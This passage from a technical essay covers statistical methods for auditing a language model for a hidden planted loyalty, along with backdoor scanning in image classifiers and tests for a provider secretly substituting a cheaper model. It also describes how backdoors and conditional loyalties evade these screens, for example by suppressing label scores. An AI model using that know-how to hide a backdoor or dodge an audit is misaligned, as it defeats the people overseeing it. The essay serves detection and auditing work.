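3. Add the margin to the rate to get an upper confidence bound, and query the unflagged candidate with the highest one.
4. Calculate each candidate's always-valid p-value, which is the smallest error level at which the lower end of its interval is at or above the ordinary rate. For an innocent candidate, the probability that this number ever falls below *x* is at most *x*.
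5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values, flag the candidates it selects, and return to step 2.

A candidate's upper bound can be high because its rate of favorable answers is high or because it has had few queries. With a margin of two standard errors, which is narrower than the real one but easier to calculate, a candidate with 55% favorable answers in 100 queries has an upper bound of 65%. Another with 50% in 25 queries has an upper bound of 70%, so the algorithm queries the second one next, although its rate is lower. If that candidate is ordinary, its bound soon falls and the algorithm moves on. If the principal gets few favorable answers early on by chance, the algorithm queries it again once the other candidates' bounds have dropped below its own.

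To control the family-wise error rate, the algorithm sends a second query in each round, about a candidate already flagged. It moves that candidate to a stricter list once the evidence passes a Bonferroni-like test. Public accusations should come only from the stricter list.

The choice of whom to query next can make the p-values dependent, so Jamieson and Jain's proof guarantees a false discovery rate of 5% only if Benjamini-Hochberg is run at about 0.12%. They recommend running it at 5% anyway, because they believe most of the gap between the two levels comes from their method of proof. An auditor who wants a guarantee without lowering the level can use e-values. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) shows that the e-BH procedure keeps its guarantee whatever rule picks the next candidate. The earlier caution about stopping rules that look at all the candidates together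 still applies.

In simulations, Jamieson and Jain's algorithm needed at most about a third as many samples as equal allocation to find 95% of the true positives. The saving was about the same compared with a method that keeps sampling each candidate until it is flagged. Optimizely, a leading platform for A/B tests, uses a version of the algorithm.

### Where the queries go

The number of queries depends on which errors the auditor wants to avoid. With *n* candidates, *k* of them favored by at least Δ, Jamieson and Jain summarize their results like this, leaving out constants and very slowly growing terms:

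| Goal | Control of the false discovery rate | Control of the family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find most of the favored candidates | *n*/Δ² | (*n* − *k*)/Δ² + *k* log(*n* − *k*)/Δ² |
| Find all of them | (*n* − *k*) log(*k*)/Δ² + *k*/Δ² | (*n* − *k*) log(*k*)/Δ² + *k* log(*n* − *k*)/Δ² |

Equal allocation needs at least *n* log(*n*/*k*)/Δ² in every case, and *n* log(*n*)/Δ² for the strictest combination, in the lower right.

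The terms multiplied by *n* − *k* count queries to innocent candidates, and those multiplied by *k* count queries to favored ones. In the upper right, each innocent candidate takes about 1/Δ² queries, enough to show that it probably doesn't have a gap as large as Δ. Only the favored candidates need the extra factor of log(*n* − *k*), which is there to rule out luck on a long list. Equal allocation applies that factor to every candidate. The factor log(*k*) appears in the lower row because, to find every member of a bloc, the auditor has to keep querying unpromising candidates for longer in case one is a member with unlucky early results.

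For 2,400 candidates the logarithm is about 7.8, so adaptive sampling could in principle reduce the number of queries by up to a factor of about eight. This is only a rough guide because the formulas omit constants, but the sequential test with 190,000 queries came close to that reduction.

The saving stops there because the auditor still has to query all the names the model doesn't favor. In the two-stage design, the principal receives at most 738 of the 568,000 queries, about 0.1%, so confirming its gap more efficiently would hardly change the total. The audit needs far fewer queries only if the auditor can reject each ordinary name with fewer of them, for instance by reading the model's probabilities directly or by choosing prompts on which a loyalty would have a larger effect.

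### Why the other names are never cleared

Jamieson and Jain emphasize that their algorithm can never stop and report that it has found every favored candidate, because an unflagged candidate might have a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million queries for a single candidate, and smaller gaps take more.

The auditor can instead state an upper limit on the gap of any favored candidate the audit missed. If a candidate scores exactly 50% in the 210 screening queries, gaps of up to 5.7 points remain plausible. For a statement that covers all 2,400 names at once, the limit for such a candidate is about 14 points, which is more than the principal's true gap. An adaptive audit saves queries by running few on each ordinary name, so it provides only weak evidence that those names aren't favored.

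An auditor can clear some names by setting a minimum gap for favoritism. If "favored" means a gap of more than five points, the auditor can show that a candidate at 50% falls short of it. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the candidate's gap and the minimum, so only names with gaps very close to five points stay undecided.

### One bet on the whole list

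An auditor who only wants to know whether the model favors anyone can combine all the evidence in one test. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, test the null hypothesis that nobody on the list is favored. The auditor uses past results to choose which candidate to query next, then bets on the model's answer, using one pot of money for all candidates. If nobody is favored, each bet is fair however the auditor chose the candidate, so the chance that the pot ever grows from $1 to $20 is at most 5%.

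Their algorithm, SPRUCE, prioritizes the candidates whose answers could make the pot grow fastest, again using an upper confidence bound. The auditor doesn't observe a candidate's best possible growth rate and has to learn both whom to bet on and how much to bet. Sandoval and colleagues prove that in the long run the pot grows as fast as if the auditor had known both from the start.

Reaching that long run may take too many queries in a search through 2,400 names. If the auditor always bets 20% of the pot, 190,000 queries about innocent candidates would shrink the pot so much that winning the money back would take about 190,000 more queries about the principal. SPRUCE would learn to bet less on ordinary names, but it would still lose money learning this about each one. Separate accounts for each candidate avoid this problem because a loss on one name doesn't affect the others. Each account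 then has to reach $48,000 instead of $20, which takes only about 390 more queries about the principal. The single pot therefore suits a short list better, such as a dozen topics on which the model might favor one suspect.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

Computer security researchers have faced a similar search problem. An attacker can train an image classifier to assign a chosen label to any picture that contains a small patch, called a trigger. A defender who suspects such a backdoor doesn't know which label the attacker chose. For each label, the scanning method Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to pictures that belong under other labels. An exceptionally small patch suggests a backdoor.

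*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that this took more than 55 hours for one model trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures with 1,000 labels. Looking for backdoors that affect only pictures of one class was impractical, because the defender has to search 999,000 pairs of original and target labels.

Optimizing each label's patch for ten steps and then continuing with only the most promising labels was not much better than guessing. Its accuracy averaged 58% over four rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition in which about half the models had backdoors. The early measurements were too noisy. In samples of models with backdoors, the attacker's label had the smallest patch only 60% to 70% of the time after a short warm-up, compared with about 90% after further optimization.

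Shen and colleagues' scanner, K-Arm, therefore keeps returning to labels it has set aside. After the warm-up, it spends about 70% of its rounds on the label whose patch is smallest or shrinking fastest, and picks a label at random in the other 30%. In the last three rounds of the competition, K-Arm was 76% to 82% accurate, compared with 51% to 58% for the method that dropped labels early, and it was also faster.

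Many of the remaining errors came from natural features. Adding a dog's nose to a picture of a cat can make a classifier label it a dog, even without a backdoor. An exhaustive search finds many such patches, which is one reason it was less accurate as well as slower. Shen and colleagues distinguish natural features from planted triggers by also searching in the opposite direction. If one small patch changes the label from cat to dog and another changes it from dog to cat, the classes are probably just similar, since a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. This check and a preliminary screen raised accuracy to between 89% and 91%. Popularity causes the same confusion in a search for a principal, and comparing the suspect model with a trusted one helps in the same way as the reverse search.

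The preliminary screen also discarded labels, cutting ImageNet's 1,000 to 20, but lost little accuracy. It used different evidence from the failed shortcut. Planting a backdoor tends to make the model score the attacker's label higher even on clean pictures, so the screen kept labels that consistently ranked high. An attacker who knows this can train the model to suppress those scores. In a test on ten small models, a strong version of this countermeasure reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 40%, though it also reduced the models' classification accuracy from 80% to 65.5%.

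So discarding names early is safe only if early evidence reliably separates the principal from most other names. In the invented example, the auditor knows it does because the gap is ten points on every topic.

### Choosing prompts as well as names

More recent work on language models also chooses queries adaptively, but mostly selects prompts. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) selects them to estimate how fairly a model treats different groups, and reports substantial savings over three other sampling methods in two case studies. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) does so to test whether a provider is secretly answering some queries with a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

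Bortolato's auditor has a local copy of the advertised model and four prompts that ask for random output: eight digits, a number from 1 to 100, a color and six coin flips. At each step, the auditor sends one prompt to the provider and generates eight replies to it with the local copy. The auditor then bets on which of the nine replies came from the provider. If the provider is honest, the nine replies are interchangeable, so no betting strategy has an advantage.

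The auditor scores each prompt by the average growth it has produced so far, plus a bonus that shrinks with each use. The highest-scoring prompt goes next, except that every prompt must get at least a tenth of all queries. The auditor soon asks for colors more often, because the substitute models differ most on that prompt.

This reduced the median number of queries before an alarm by 8% to 61% compared with choosing prompts at random. The largest reduction, from 59 queries to 23, was for a betting method that used advance knowledge of one possible substitute model. Methods that learned only during the audit reduced the median by 8% to 47%. The method with advance knowledge was the fastest whenever the provider used a substitute, but it never raised an alarm when the provider made the advertised model's replies less varied. Splitting the initial stake between that method and one that learned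 during the audit worked in every scenario. An auditor with a theory about the principal could likewise split the stake between a method based on that theory and one that learns during the audit.

All of this depends on comparing replies to the same prompt. When Bortolato compared the provider's reply with local replies to a randomly chosen prompt, the audit falsely flagged an honest provider every time. The equivalent mistake in a name-swap audit is to let the mix of topics differ between names. An auditor who chooses queries adaptively can easily make this mistake unless they compare names only within the same template.

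Even with the right comparison, the average over adaptively chosen prompts does not measure the model's usual behavior. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests that seek out difficult cases cannot support conclusions about average performance. After flagging a candidate, the auditor should therefore measure its overall gap on a new random sample of templates.

Choosing prompts can save more in an audit for favoritism than in Bortolato's experiments if the loyalty is strong on a few topics. Suppose the model gives the principal a favorable answer every time on one topic out of five, and half the time on the others. An auditor who spreads queries evenly over the topics and bets 20% each time needs about 535 queries to reach the bar for an accusation. If the auditor instead keeps a separate account for each topic and always bets the whole account, the bar is five times higher because each candidate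 has five accounts, but 18 favorable answers in a row are enough to reach it. An account for a topic without favoritism is empty after two queries on average, so ruling out an ordinary candidate takes only about ten. Betting everything is too fragile for a real audit because a single unfavorable answer would clear the principal on that topic. More cautious bets would keep part of the saving.

### When the screen discards the principal

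The main objection to early screening is that it can discard the favored party when the loyalty is conditional, which is the kind a careful attacker would plant. The screen measures the average gap, and a conditional loyalty produces a small one. If the model always says yes to the principal on one topic in 50 and treats it normally otherwise, the average gap is one percentage point. The principal then passes the 210-query screen only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an innocent candidate. Equal allocation with 610 queries would almost certainly miss the loyalty too, but with screening the auditor never queries the discarded names again, so later queries can't correct the mistake.

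One remedy is an exploration floor, like K-Arm's random choices or Bortolato's minimum of a tenth per prompt. If the auditor spends a further 57,000 queries, a tenth of the two-stage total, on the discarded names, each gets about 25. This helps if the screen missed the principal by chance. It helps much less if the loyalty is conditional. If the relevant topic comes up in one prompt in 50, there is about a 60% chance that 25 randomly chosen prompts would all miss it. Even if one prompt did hit the topic, a single yes would not be enough to show loyalty.

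Varying the conditions in the first stage works better. The auditor can divide the 210 screening queries among 21 topics, with ten different prompts on each, and pass any candidate that has a high average or gets ten favorable answers out of ten on any topic. An ordinary candidate gets a perfect score on at least one topic about 2% of the time, so lowering the significance level for the average from 5% to 3% keeps the number of candidates that pass at about 120.

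A principal that always gets a favorable answer on one of the 21 topics now passes the screen every time, up from about 17% with the average alone. In the retest, 12 favorable answers out of 12 new prompts on that topic are enough to flag the principal, even after correcting for 121 tests. The new screen is slightly worse at catching a principal with a steady ten-point advantage, which passes about 85% of the time, down from 89.5%. Real templates differ in their favorable rates, so the auditor would have to compare each topic score with other names' scores on the same prompts.

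The topic rule is much weaker if the loyalty is not absolute. A principal that gets a yes 80% of the time on its topic has only about an 11% chance of getting ten yeses out of ten. Lowering the threshold to nine raises this to about 38% but also passes about 20% of the innocent candidates, roughly 490 names. Detecting such a loyalty reliably takes more prompts per topic for all 2,400 candidates, which uses up some of the queries that screening saved. And if the loyalty depends on a condition that none of the 21 topics includes, the principal looks ordinary in both stages, and adaptive sampling directs the remaining queries to other names.
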